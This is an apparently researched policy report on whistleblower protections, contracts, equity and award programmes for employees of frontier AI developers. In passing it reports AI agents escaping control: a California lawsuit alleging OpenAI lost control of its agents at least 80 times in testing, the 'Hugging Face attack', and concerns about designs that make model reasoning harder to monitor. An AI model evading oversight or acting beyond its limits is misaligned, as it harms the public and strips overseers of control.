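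If she sued, she would first have to show that the law protected her objections. Concerns about child safety would rarely meet SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, so she might have to rely on section 1102.5 and identify a law that she reasonably believed the company was breaking. The timing would then help her argue that her objections contributed to the dismissal. OpenAI would have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her over the accusation against her even if she had never objected.

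The outcome would depend on when the allegation first arose, how OpenAI investigated it, how it had treated other managers accused of similar conduct, and whether the decision-makers knew about her objections. OpenAI would hold most of those records, and she would probably need a lawsuit to get them. Even with the records, it can be hard to tell who made a decision. Murray's jurors asked the judge whether "UBS" meant only the person with the final say or also people who had contributed informally, perhaps by failing to fight for him.

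Sayidali and colleagues conclude that almost no one can prove that her dismissal was retaliation. That fairly describes what outsiders can know, but it understates her legal position. In court, she would first have to show that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, and OpenAI would then carry the heavier burden of proof. The company also has a legitimate interest in protecting her colleagues. If she did discriminate against one of them, a rule that shielded her because she had recently objected to a launch would leave him unprotected. The public accounts do not establish which side is right.

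### How often employees win

Most retaliation complaints do not end in a finding for the employee. The Labor Department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) handles complaints under more than 20 federal whistleblower laws. Safety News Alert reported these outcomes for 2014:

| Outcome | Share of OSHA determinations, 2014 |
|---|---|
| OSHA found that the complaint had merit | 2% |
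| The parties settled | 22% |
| OSHA dismissed the complaint | 51% |
| The employee withdrew it | 22% |
| The employee moved it to federal court | 3% |

These figures are old, and the 2% understates the employees' prospects, since a settlement may bring money or a job back. They are also a weak guide to how AI employees would do. OSHA reports that 2,688 of the 3,649 cases it completed in fiscal year 2023 arose under the general workplace-safety law, which does not let employees sue over retaliation themselves. Only 114 were Sarbanes-Oxley cases, down from 163 in 2018.

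California's Labor Commissioner has a similar record. CalMatters' *Reduce retaliation against workers* reports that workers won 9 of the 237 retaliation cases the office completed in 2021, and that 4,878 claims were pending by April 2023. An engineer who can find a lawyer would do better to go to court, particularly if she wants an early order.

The federal process may change before any AI law uses it. A Labor Department proposal for fiscal year 2027, described on JD Supra, would cut OSHA's whistleblower staff by about a third, to 76, and leave them only the workplace-safety claims. Complaints under the other laws would go elsewhere in the department.

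The 180 days in Grassley's bill is only the wait before an employee may sue, and the lawsuit itself can take far longer. UBS dismissed Murray in 2012. More than 13 years later, after a trial, two appeals and a Supreme Court decision in his favour, he still had no final judgment. Few cases go through so many rounds, but a well-funded employer can afford them more easily than a dismissed employee can.

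### What a successful claim pays

The jury awarded Murray $903,300, which the law firm Miller Nash divides into $653,300 in back pay (lost wages) and $250,000 for non-economic harm. His legal fees and costs came to a further $1.77 million, almost twice the award, so he would have lost money overall if he had paid them himself. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that UBS owed him neither sum after the 2025 ruling.

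SB 53 lets a court order a developer to pay a successful employee's legal fees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* advises employers that covered employees can also sue for damages. Section 1107.1 keeps every other remedy under California law available, including the older claim for dismissal in violation of public policy, which can bring punitive damages.

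Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code (2024) adds a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, which goes to the employee. LawAI points out that this will not deter a company with more than $500 million in revenue, though it thinks a lawsuit for damages might. The penalty applies only to breaches of section 1102.5, so an engineer who reported a danger but no violation of law might not receive it. Unlike SB 53, the section also bars an employer from retaliating against an employee for refusing to take part in a violation or for being related to a whistleblower. The protection for relatives partly answers LawAI's concern about couples who both work in AI, but only if they have the same employer.

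Grassley's bill would guarantee a successful employee more.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | First step and deadline | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, section 1107.1 | In force | Lawsuit, probably within three years; or Labor Commissioner, within one year | Early injunction, damages, legal fees |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Proposed | Labor Department, within 90 days | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, compensatory damages, legal fees |
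| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | In force | Labor Department, within 180 days | Reinstatement, back pay with interest, special damages, legal fees |
| Energy Reorganization Act, section 211 | In force | Labor Department, within 180 days | Reinstatement, back pay, compensatory damages, legal fees |

The bill would also stop employers from forcing these disputes into arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides the case, usually out of public view. SB 53 has no such clause. Federal law generally makes arbitration agreements enforceable and overrides state laws that single them out, so a Californian who signed one when she was hired might never get a jury trial.

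Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act, which protects nuclear workers, uses the same two-step burden of proof as both AI laws and lets a worker go to federal court if the Labor Department has not decided within a year. Its remedies for the worker are slightly weaker than those in Grassley's bill. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's own rules also forbid plant operators to retaliate, and the Commission can fine an operator or act against its licence even if the worker never files a claim. Both AI laws lack this kind of enforcement. AI developers hold no comparable licence, and SB 53's penalty of up to $1 million applies to breaches of its transparency chapter, not to retaliation. How much an AI developer pays for retaliating therefore depends largely on whether the employee sues.

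### Unvested equity

Back pay best compensates people who earn mostly wages. Senior staff at AI developers may receive much of their pay as equity that vests over several years, so they gain full rights to the shares only if they are still employed on certain dates. Dismissal usually ends vesting.

Suppose the engineer earned $300,000 a year, held $3 million in shares due to vest over the next three years, and found another job at the same salary after six months. Her lost wages would be $150,000, which Grassley's bill would double to $300,000. If the court counted only wages, she would recover less than a tenth of her loss, ignoring any shares from her new employer. If her former employer's value doubled, the shares she lost would be worth $6 million, but her back pay would be the same.

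The bill does not mention equity. A court might treat shares that would have vested before judgment as back pay and double their value, or it might include them in compensatory damages without doubling. The company could reply that the employee might have left anyway, and that nobody can reliably price shares that are not publicly traded. The drafters could settle part of this by defining back pay to include equity that would have vested.

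Reinstatement with the same seniority might restore a dismissed employee's vesting schedule, but it could come years later and return her to the managers she had reported. An early injunction under California law could be worth more to her than later damages, because her shares should keep vesting if a judge keeps her employed while the case continues.

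## How contracts and equity keep staff silent

An employee who resigns normally keeps their vested shares. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and told them they could lose those shares if they refused. Laws against retaliation are little help here because they protect people who file reports, and someone who has made such a promise may never file one.

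### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI employees often received most of their expected pay in equity. A separation letter that Vox published in May 2024 gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release of legal claims if they wanted to keep their vested shares. The exit documents also required confidentiality and banned them from disparaging the company. According to Vox's first report, as quoted by Futurism, the ban lasted for life, and even acknowledging that the agreement existed would breach it.

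In two cases OpenAI gave people seven days to sign and resisted when they asked for more time to find a lawyer. Most people signed. When one man refused and sought legal advice, the company stopped threatening to cancel his shares and instead told him that he could not take part in future tender offers, the organised sales in which investors buy shares from a private company's staff. Because OpenAI's shares did not trade on an exchange, he might have been unable to sell his for years.

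Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, also refused to sign. He had nearly $2 million in vested equity at stake, according to Sayidali and colleagues, and he estimated this was at least 85% of his family's net worth. He wanted to remain free to criticise OpenAI, though he did not yet know what he would say. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined.

OpenAI backed down within a week of Vox's first report. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then found his signature on the 2023 incorporation documents of the company that held the equity. Those documents let OpenAI reduce a dismissed employee's vested holdings to zero at its sole discretion. Altman may not have read the clause before signing, but his signature made his ignorance harder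 to excuse.

On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was freeing "a majority" of them from the ban on criticism. Those with mutual agreements, in which OpenAI had also promised not to disparage the employee, remained bound.

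The agreements may never have been enforceable. A contract normally requires each side to give something new, and Vox reported that departing employees received only equity they had already earned. OpenAI could have argued that its equity documents had always made those shares conditional on signing a release. Few people would risk millions of dollars on how a judge might rule, so the threat of losing equity could keep them silent without a lawsuit.

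### The open letter and the SEC complaint

Kokotajlo was one of the 13 people who signed the open letter of June 2024, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any AI company to sign openly. The letter asked companies to:

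- stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and stop using vested equity to punish such criticism;
- create a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation;
- let current and former staff raise concerns publicly, provided they protect trade secrets;
- refrain from retaliating against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

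The request about publishing confidential information is the hardest for a company to accept, because an employee could decide for herself that the other processes had failed. The signatories conceded that staff should not release secrets unnecessarily and that, once an adequate anonymous process existed, staff should use it first.

That same month, anonymous whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces American securities law, and followed up with a letter on 1 July. According to Law360's *SEC Urged To Investigate OpenAI For Anti-Whistleblower NDAs*, they alleged that OpenAI's agreements required employees to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up any government payment for whistleblowing. Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman about the agreements on 1 August.

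The complaint has led to no publicly known SEC order against OpenAI over the agreements. A lawyer for the whistleblowers said the SEC had responded, but The Washington Post, in *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*, could not determine whether the agency had opened an investigation. The SEC does not usually announce that it has closed an investigation without charges, so it may have examined the complaint and dropped it.

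### What a confidentiality agreement can forbid

Technology companies routinely ask new employees to sign confidentiality agreements. These agreements can lawfully stop an engineer from publishing her employer's source code or taking its model designs to a competitor, but not from making a report that a whistleblower law protects. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to adopt or enforce any policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected disclosure. They also may not enter into contracts that stop a covered employee from reporting violations under section 1102.5. Grassley's bill would prevent employees from waiving its protections in any contract.

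Another problem is that her server logs may contain trade secrets. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 makes her immune from liability under federal and state trade-secret law if she discloses them in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Employers must mention this immunity in their confidentiality agreements. An employer that fails to tell an employee about it cannot recover punitive damages or legal fees from her under the act.

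This immunity does not cover all the reports that SB 53 protects, which include reports of catastrophic dangers that break no law. If the engineer sends the Attorney General her logs as evidence of such a danger, the company might still sue her for disclosing trade secrets. She could argue that the lawsuit is retaliation, but that argument is untested. She would be safer if she could also identify a breach of the company's framework, or describe the danger without handing over the logs. The EU Whistleblower Directive avoids much of this difficulty by treating trade secrets in a protected report as lawfully disclosed.

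Under the SEC's Rule 21F-17, "no person" may impede someone from reporting a possible securities violation to the agency, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement. The rule therefore covers private companies as well as listed ones. Whistleblower Network News reports that the OpenAI whistleblowers' law firm cited this rule and the trade-secret immunity against the company's agreements.

In 2023, the SEC used the rule against Monolith Resources, a privately held energy and technology company. Monolith's separation agreements allowed former employees to report to the SEC but required them to give up any award for doing so. The company paid $225,000 without admitting or denying the findings. One of the terms OpenAI allegedly used closely resembles Monolith's. In 2024, the SEC charged seven public companies under the same rule, and the law firm Jenner & Block warned employers that they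 could break it unintentionally while trying to obtain a full release.

The rule covers only possible securities violations, so it has limited use for AI safety. It would help the engineer if her employer had lied to investors about a safety test, but she would need another law if she merely thought the test was dangerous.

### Promises not to criticise

A non-disparagement clause can forbid someone from expressing a negative opinion even if it reveals nothing secret. A former employee who called a developer reckless might breach one even if all her evidence came from newspapers. Companies are generally allowed to pay for such a promise, usually with severance, and some employees are glad to accept.

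California has restricted these clauses since 2022. A separation agreement there generally cannot stop an employee from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace, even to the public. The employer must also give the employee at least five business days to consult a lawyer. OpenAI's seven-day deadline would usually have included exactly five business days, the legal minimum.

These rules give little protection to someone who wants to warn the public about a danger that breaks no law, and SB 53 does not protect public warnings either. So a developer could probably still pay a departing safety researcher never to criticise its lawful risks in public.

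An arbitration clause can make such a promise easier to enforce. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Meta, signed a non-disparagement agreement when she left. In March 2025 Meta obtained an emergency order from an arbitrator requiring her to stop promoting her memoir about the company. She still testified to a Senate subcommittee the next month. An arbitration clause cannot stop an employee from reporting to a regulator or the regulator from suing. The ban on forced arbitration in Grassley's bill probably would not cover a case like Meta's, in which the company was enforcing its own contract.

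### Shares that staff own but cannot sell

A private company can usually decide who may sell its shares and when. In at least two OpenAI tender offers, former employees could sell up to $2 million of shares and current employees up to $10 million, according to CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024). Former employees also typically had to wait months longer to sell. A separate clause let the company force people to sell their shares at "fair market value" whenever it chose. Former employees who hoped to sell therefore had a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, even without a ban on criticism.

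In June 2024 OpenAI set the same limit on share sales for current and former employees, and let former employees who had joined competitors take part. It also promised not to enforce the forced-sale clause. Current employees' one remaining advantage is that OpenAI gives them priority when staff offer more shares than investors want.

Access to these sales is now worth far more. CzechCrunch's *Včera ajťáci, dnes mají miliony dolarů na účtech* reports that about 600 current and former employees sold shares worth an average of $11 million each in October 2025, about 12 times what the jury awarded Trevor Murray for his dismissal by UBS. Excluding someone from a sale for making a protected disclosure could count as retaliation. But SB 53 does not say whether it still protects covered employees after they leave, whereas Grassley's bill expressly covers former employees.

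Unvested shares, which employees ordinarily and lawfully lose when they resign, can also discourage people from leaving to speak out. Jacob Coxon, who publicly accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing ahead irresponsibly, left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. He still held shares in OpenAI when he criticised it, which is evidence that equity does not silence everyone.

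Jacobs reports in *OpenAI's employee compensation dwarfs every major tech IPO* that OpenAI has ended its six-month wait for vesting. A new employee can now leave early without losing all their stock. But the company's stock pay averages about $1.5 million per worker, so many employees still have a lot to lose by resigning.

### Why companies want secrecy

Developers have good reasons to keep some information secret. A competitor could use a leaked model architecture (the model's internal design) to catch up without doing the same research. A leak could also help someone build a dangerous model or attack an existing one. In autumn 2026 Anthropic agreed to give staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, "employee-like access" to its systems, but told its own employees not to share model architectures with METR's staff because it considered the risk of a leak too high.

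Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who had raised concerns about new model designs that might make models' reasoning harder for people to monitor. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI suspected them of leaking information about its designs to an outside safety researcher. Its security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages. All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company.

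OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired violated clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company blamed how he had communicated with METR but gave no details and put nothing in writing.

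Because SB 53 does not protect reports to outside evaluators, a developer can forbid its staff from discussing model designs with METR, even while METR is working for it. But it may not use that rule as a pretext for punishing an employee who gave a manager a protected warning. The public accounts do not establish whether OpenAI used such a pretext. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* points out that the remaining employees also have trouble telling, because a company that had retaliated would have strong reasons to deny it. Korbak wants companies to write clear rules on how staff may talk to auditors. Such rules would also help an employer prove that it had dismissed someone for a real breach.

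### What companies promise

OpenAI had set up an anonymous hotline by June 2024, according to The Decoder. That October it published a whistleblowing policy that forbids retaliation against people who raise concerns in good faith. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that OpenAI was the only one of seven developers that had published its full policy. The institute called the industry's lack of transparency about these policies a weakness.

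Anthropic acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses. In its October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, the company promised that any such clause would leave people free to raise safety concerns and to reveal that the clause existed.

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, but not to publish their whistleblowing policies. The company must give the person who made a report monthly updates, and must share reports with its officers and directors at least quarterly. This meets part of the open letter's request for anonymous reporting, but the channel does not reach an independent organisation. No major developer is known to have promised to protect people who publish confidential information after other processes have failed. In California, someone who does this could still be dismissed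 and sued.

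## Where a report goes, and whether to pay for it

If the engineer decides to report, she must choose where to send her logs. She could use her company's anonymous channel, write to an attorney general, or write to the European Commission if her employer offers its models in Europe. The recipients differ in whether they could understand a server log, how well they could hide her name, and what they could do about the danger. None of these channels would pay her, although American regulators have paid people who reported securities fraud and car defects.

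### The company's anonymous channel

The people most likely to understand the logs are the engineer's colleagues. But SB 53 requires large frontier developers only to have a "reasonable internal process" and does not specify who should run it. LawAI warns that a company could give the job to its in-house lawyers, who owe their duty to the company, or to an executive whom a report accuses.

The company's quarterly reports to its directors provide some check, because they must also cover its responses. The company need not show a report to a director the employee has accused. But most directors know less about test environments than the engineer's manager, whose explanation they would probably read alongside her warning. The timetable is also slow, and a test that starts next week may be over before her first monthly update arrives.

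The channel must accept anonymous reports, but the contents of a report can identify its writer. If only eight people can see the logs the engineer describes, her manager can narrow the search to those eight. LawAI thinks companies could probably work out who wrote a report, especially if only covered employees can use the channel, and SB 53 does not explicitly forbid them to try. The act also doesn't require companies to publish how many reports they receive, so outsiders cannot tell whether employees trust these channels.

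### The attorneys general of California and New York

California's Attorney General runs a whistleblower hotline under the state's Labor Code and must refer calls to whichever authority is best placed to review them. Section 1102.7 of the code requires officials to keep a caller's identity confidential during their initial review, so LawAI slightly overstates the problem when it writes that the state's outside channels have no confidentiality requirements. The section does not require confidentiality after that review, and the engineer might have to testify if the state sued. SB 53 separately exempts covered employees' reports from public-records requests.

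Early in 2026, LawAI urged the Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services to acquire specialised expertise and work closely together. The Office receives the companies' incident reports. If the engineer described an escape that her employer had never reported, for example, the Attorney General's staff would have to ask the Office to be sure the company had hidden it.

LawAI also doubted that the Attorney General had a clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law. A lawsuit may now settle part of that question. On 16 November 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that its testing created a public nuisance and that the company engaged in unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Neither claim depends on a breach of SB 53. If a court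 accepts the nuisance claim, the state could sue over some dangers that no AI law forbids, and would have more use for a warning like the engineer's. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

Bonta's investigators have had trouble getting information from OpenAI. They opened their inquiry in September and served a subpoena later that month. The complaint, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, alleges that OpenAI answered with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but has not answered detailed questions about those incidents.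 OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office. An employee who knew which logs existed could tell the investigators what to demand without sending them any files.

On 17 September 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James publicly urged workers to report dangerous or potentially unlawful conduct in AI development (Gurrieri, 2026, *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity*). Our Town Downtown's *Prosecutors vs. AI* describes a secure portal where people can file confidential complaints about "unsafe and illegal conduct".

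James invited reports on more subjects than she can currently sue over. A legal alert on Mondaq names three statutes that her office might use. The SHIELD Act requires companies to secure personal data, and the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers hacking, but a skipped safety test might breach neither. The third, the RAISE Act, is not yet in effect, so for now the office would have to use a more general law to act on the engineer's warning.

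The office is still building its technical skill. On 17 November James announced an AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency Unit, which will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act and advise other investigators in her office. Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) reported in late November that the unit appears to be the first state enforcement team devoted solely to AI, and that James was still looking for attorneys to staff it. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) adds that the unit will work closely with the office's technology bureau. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, companies will instead send their incident reports to the new office in the Department of Financial Services, which will also write the detailed rules on safety and incident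 reporting.

Using the New York portal may be risky for an engineer in California. SB 53's list of recipients does not include another state's attorney general, so she might have to rely on section 1102.5 and identify a violation of law. No public figures show how many AI workers have used the portal. California's first summary of covered employees' reports is due in 2027.

Outside evaluators understand the technology better than most prosecutors do, so an attorney general could hire them to read employees' reports. The Wall Street Journal reports that OpenAI ran a pilot in which researchers from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research worked inside the company to assess its safety systems. METR said that OpenAI redacted some of the findings it could share.

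### The European Union's tool

The European Commission's AI Office opened its own channel in late November 2025. The Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts reports from people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models or of certain other AI systems that the AI Office supervises. Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, says these people include employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies. A contractor whom SB 53 leaves out can therefore use the channel.

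The tool lets a whistleblower attach documents, write in any official EU language and stay anonymous. It also gives her a secure inbox, where the AI Office can ask her questions without learning who she is. That could matter a lot for technical evidence, because an investigator who misunderstands an anonymous letter can't ask its writer what she meant. A separate channel, the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*, is open to people without a professional connection, but they must identify themselves.

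The AI Office probably has more relevant expertise than either attorney general, since its main job is to enforce the AI Act. It can also do more with a report, because since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from a provider of general-purpose models and to evaluate a model itself. It could therefore check the engineer's claim about a weak test environment without relying on her employer's account. The Commission's page on the tool gives no figures on how many people have used it.

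BABL AI's *EU Launches Secure Whistleblower Tool to Report Suspected AI Act Violations* explains that people who reported breaches of the AI Act had to rely mainly on anonymity for the tool's first eight months. The EU Whistleblower Directive now protects them too, but an engineer in California would probably still have to rely on anonymity, because SB 53 does not mention foreign authorities and no court has decided whether section 1102.5 covers reports to them.

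She should also avoid sending files abroad without advice. If they contain technology under American export controls, sending them to Brussels could require a licence. Classified information is more restricted. A developer that works for defence or intelligence agencies may hold some, and an employee may give it only to people authorised to receive it, such as an agency's inspector general or, by set procedures, the intelligence committees of Congress. The trade-secret immunity does not excuse breaches of either set of rules. She can often avoid the problem by reporting that a test failed and leaving out the technical details.

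### Programmes that pay for tips

An award programme pays a whistleblower a share of the money that the government collects because of her tip. Congress created the best-known one in 2010 at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It pays between 10% and 30% of the money collected in cases where the sanctions exceed $1 million. The whistleblower must volunteer original information that leads to a successful case. The SEC pays the awards from a fund of sanctions collected from violators.

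The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes how the agency chooses the percentage. The agency presumes that a whistleblower should get the full 30% if that would be $5 million or less and nothing she did counts against her. In other cases it considers how important her information was and how much she helped the investigators. It may pay more if she first used her company's internal channel, which it does not require. It may pay less if she took part in the wrongdoing or waited too long to report it, and it cut eight awards for delay in fiscal year 2025.

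In fiscal year 2025 the SEC awarded more than $60 million to 48 people. The year before, it awarded over $255 million to 47, according to the whistleblower law firm Phillips & Cohen. Half of the difference comes from one award of about $98 million, shared by two people. Outten & Golden (2026), another firm that represents whistleblowers, notes that the agency had also lost 17% of its staff. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments* cites advocates who warn that people will stop reporting if the SEC keeps denying awards, though these advocates have an interest in larger payments. Tips rose in 2025, from about 25,000 to about 27,000.

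Congress set up a similar programme for car safety in 2015, also with a share of 10% to 30% and a threshold of $1 million. Its first award went to Kim Gwang-ho, a Hyundai engineer in South Korea. In 2016 he told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration that Hyundai was mishandling engine defects, and the company fired him later that year. In 2020 Hyundai and its affiliate Kia agreed to penalties of $210 million for recalling more than 1.6 million vehicles too slowly and giving the agency inaccurate information. A year later the agency awarded Kim more than $24 million.

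The award was about 30% of $81 million, the part of the penalty the companies paid in cash. The rest of the penalty was money they had to spend on safety improvements, plus penalties they would owe only if they broke the agreement. Kim waited five years for his money. But his case resembles the engineer's more closely than most securities cases do, because he was a technical employee with evidence of a physical danger.

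No law in force pays specifically for tips about AI safety. SB 53 has no award programme, and Grassley's bill would protect whistleblowers without paying them. A separate bill would pay for tips about smuggled chips, and the False Claims Act already rewards people who expose fraud on government contracts. An AI employee could claim an SEC award if her company had lied to investors about a safety test. Such lies may become easier to identify as developers sell shares to the public. Anthropic did so in November 2026, as the commentator Zvi noted in *AI #195*.

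### What happened to thirty whistleblowers

Whether payment would bring in more reports depends partly on why people report. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 whistleblowers from 15 industries, in cases from 1978 to 2020. Beri and Baker drew the cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, an advocacy group. They spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, reading interviews and news reports and recording details such as the person's job, motives and treatment afterwards.

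Where the sources left a fact uncertain, the result is a range. The lower figure assumes the fact was absent in every unclear case, and the upper figure assumes it was present.

| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Worked for the organisation responsible | At least 90% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Lost their job unjustly | 20–30% |
| Had a moral motive | At least 87% |
| Held a grudge | At least 33% |
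| Hoped for money from outside the organisation | 17% |
| Feared retaliation before reporting | 43–83% |
| Doubted that anyone would act on the report | 40–83% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |

Half of the whistleblowers first reported to someone inside their organisation, but at least 83% eventually went outside it. This pattern is consistent with an engineer warning her manager first and approaching the state only after he ignores her. Of the four people who sought anonymity, two later had their identities exposed.

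These percentages describe famous whistleblowers whose reports succeeded, so they are poor estimates for whistleblowers in general. Dismissals make better news stories, which may raise the share who suffered retaliation. Anonymous whistleblowers rarely become famous, so the 13% is probably too low. The sample also leaves out everyone who saw wrongdoing and kept quiet. Many of them may have had strong moral objections too, in which case conscience would not explain why only some people reported.

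The 17% is an even weaker guide to the effect of awards, because it represents five people and most of the 30 had no programme that could have paid them. Beri and Baker count only four who used a legal process that might have brought them money, and one of them had filed a retaliation claim, which compensates a loss instead of rewarding a tip. They therefore base their support for awards mainly on other research, including Wallmeier's 2023 review of experiments, which found that payment makes people more likely to report.

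### When a report is worth its cost

A simple rule shows how awards, protections and penalties work together. A person reports if

q × a × S + m > c

Here q is the chance that the authorities collect a sanction because of the report, S is the size of the sanction, and a is her share of it. The moral value she places on reporting is m, and her personal cost is c, both in dollars. A law against retaliation and a channel that keeps her anonymous both lower c. Investigators who can understand her evidence raise q.

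Suppose California adopted an award programme and the engineer expected to lose $2 million by reporting, about the value of the equity Daniel Kokotajlo risked by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement.

| Hypothetical sanction | Her share | Award if the state is certain to collect | Average award if the chance is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million fine, SB 53's maximum for one violation | 30% | $300,000 | $30,000 |
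| $600 million fine | 10% | $60 million | $6 million |
| Loss of chips or contracts, with no fine | 30% | $0 | $0 |

Even if she were certain to receive a $300,000 award, she would be $1.7 million short, and she would report only if she valued acting on her conscience at that much or more. With the larger fine, the award alone would cover her expected loss if her chance of collecting it were above one in thirty. A fine of $1 million would not qualify under the SEC's rules, which require sanctions of more than $1 million. California could exceed that threshold by proving two violations in the same case, but the award would still be only $600,000. A legislature that copied the SEC's programme into SB 53 without raising the fines would give safety staff at the largest developers little financial reason to report.

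The rule ignores the years an award can take to arrive, and it treats a 10% chance of $60 million as equal to $6 million in cash, which most people would not. It also treats m as fixed, although a report feels more worthwhile if someone is likely to act on it. Beri and Baker found that many whistleblowers doubted anyone would act on their reports, which suggests that skilled investigators would encourage reports even without an award. The cost is also uncertain. If the engineer thought she had only an even chance of losing her $2 million, c would be $1 million.

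Economists usually ask how large an award the government should offer. In Beri and Baker's account of a 2016 model by Givati, the best award rises with the wrongdoer's gain from breaking the law and the whistleblower's loss from reporting it. Both may be very large at a frontier developer. Beri and Baker therefore suggest paying more than the SEC's 10% to 30%, unless the fines are large enough to make up the difference. They add that the award must stay below the fine, or a company and its employee could stage a violation and split the profit.

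### Penalties that produce no money

A percentage award is worth nothing if the sanction is a ban or an order to change practices. In 2025 the SEC approved an award for a whistleblower whose information had saved its staff a lot of time, but paid nothing because it had collected no money. The same would happen to the engineer if her report led the government to cut off her employer's chips or contracts, even if that cost the company billions. In his suit against OpenAI, Bonta wants a court to order changes in the company's practices and to make it give up any profits from the risky ones. Under an SEC-style programme, only the order to give up profits could produce an award.

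Tying awards to fines could also encourage whistleblowers to delay. An employee who learns of a planned dangerous test has the best chance of preventing harm if she reports it before the test begins. But if no violation has occurred yet, there may be nothing to fine, and she might earn more by waiting. The SEC's reductions for delay only partly discourage this, because she would still get a reduced award, whereas an early warning might earn her nothing.

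A legislature could pay fixed sums instead. The State Department's Rewards for Justice programme already does this for information about terrorism and foreign cyberattacks, where there is often no fine to share. An AI programme could pay from a fund whenever a tip led to a stop order or a lost contract, with the amount depending on how serious the danger was. Officials would have to put a price on harm that never happened, which is harder than taking a percentage of a fine, and whistleblowers might trust the result less.

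### False tips and moral motives

A large award also gives people a reason to send bad tips. About 12,000 of the 27,000 tips the SEC received in 2025 came from two people. The agency can permanently bar someone who files three or more frivolous claims for awards, and it barred five people that year. Because that power is aimed at award claims, it may not stop someone who sends thousands of tips without claiming an award.

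Beri and Baker argue that false tips do little harm to compliance unless they lead to punishment. If investigators often punished innocent companies, a developer could expect fines whether or not it obeyed the law, and would have less reason to obey it. Investigators can preserve the incentive to comply by rejecting nearly all false tips, but sorting tips takes staff. Beri and Baker cite an estimate that only 30 to 50 SEC employees do this work, which would mean at least 540 tips each in 2025. An AI office would probably receive far fewer tips, since few people work on frontier models. Each tip might take longer to check, though, and during a slow check a dangerous test could go ahead or a safe one could be delayed.

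The other common objection is that payment could "crowd out" moral motives, so that a person who would have reported from conscience is deterred by the fear of looking greedy. In the rule, the award would then lower m. Small awards are the most likely to backfire. If the engineer's average award is $30,000 and the offer makes reporting feel worth $100,000 less to her, she becomes less likely to report. With an average award of $6 million, the same loss would hardly matter.

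According to Beri and Baker, Wallmeier's review found conflicting experimental evidence on whether payment weakens moral motives. They also cite a study of whistleblowers who had sued drug companies under the False Claims Act and could receive a share of the proceeds. These whistleblowers still gave integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives. This is some evidence that people can act on conscience even when they stand to gain money, though they have an obvious reason to describe themselves that way.

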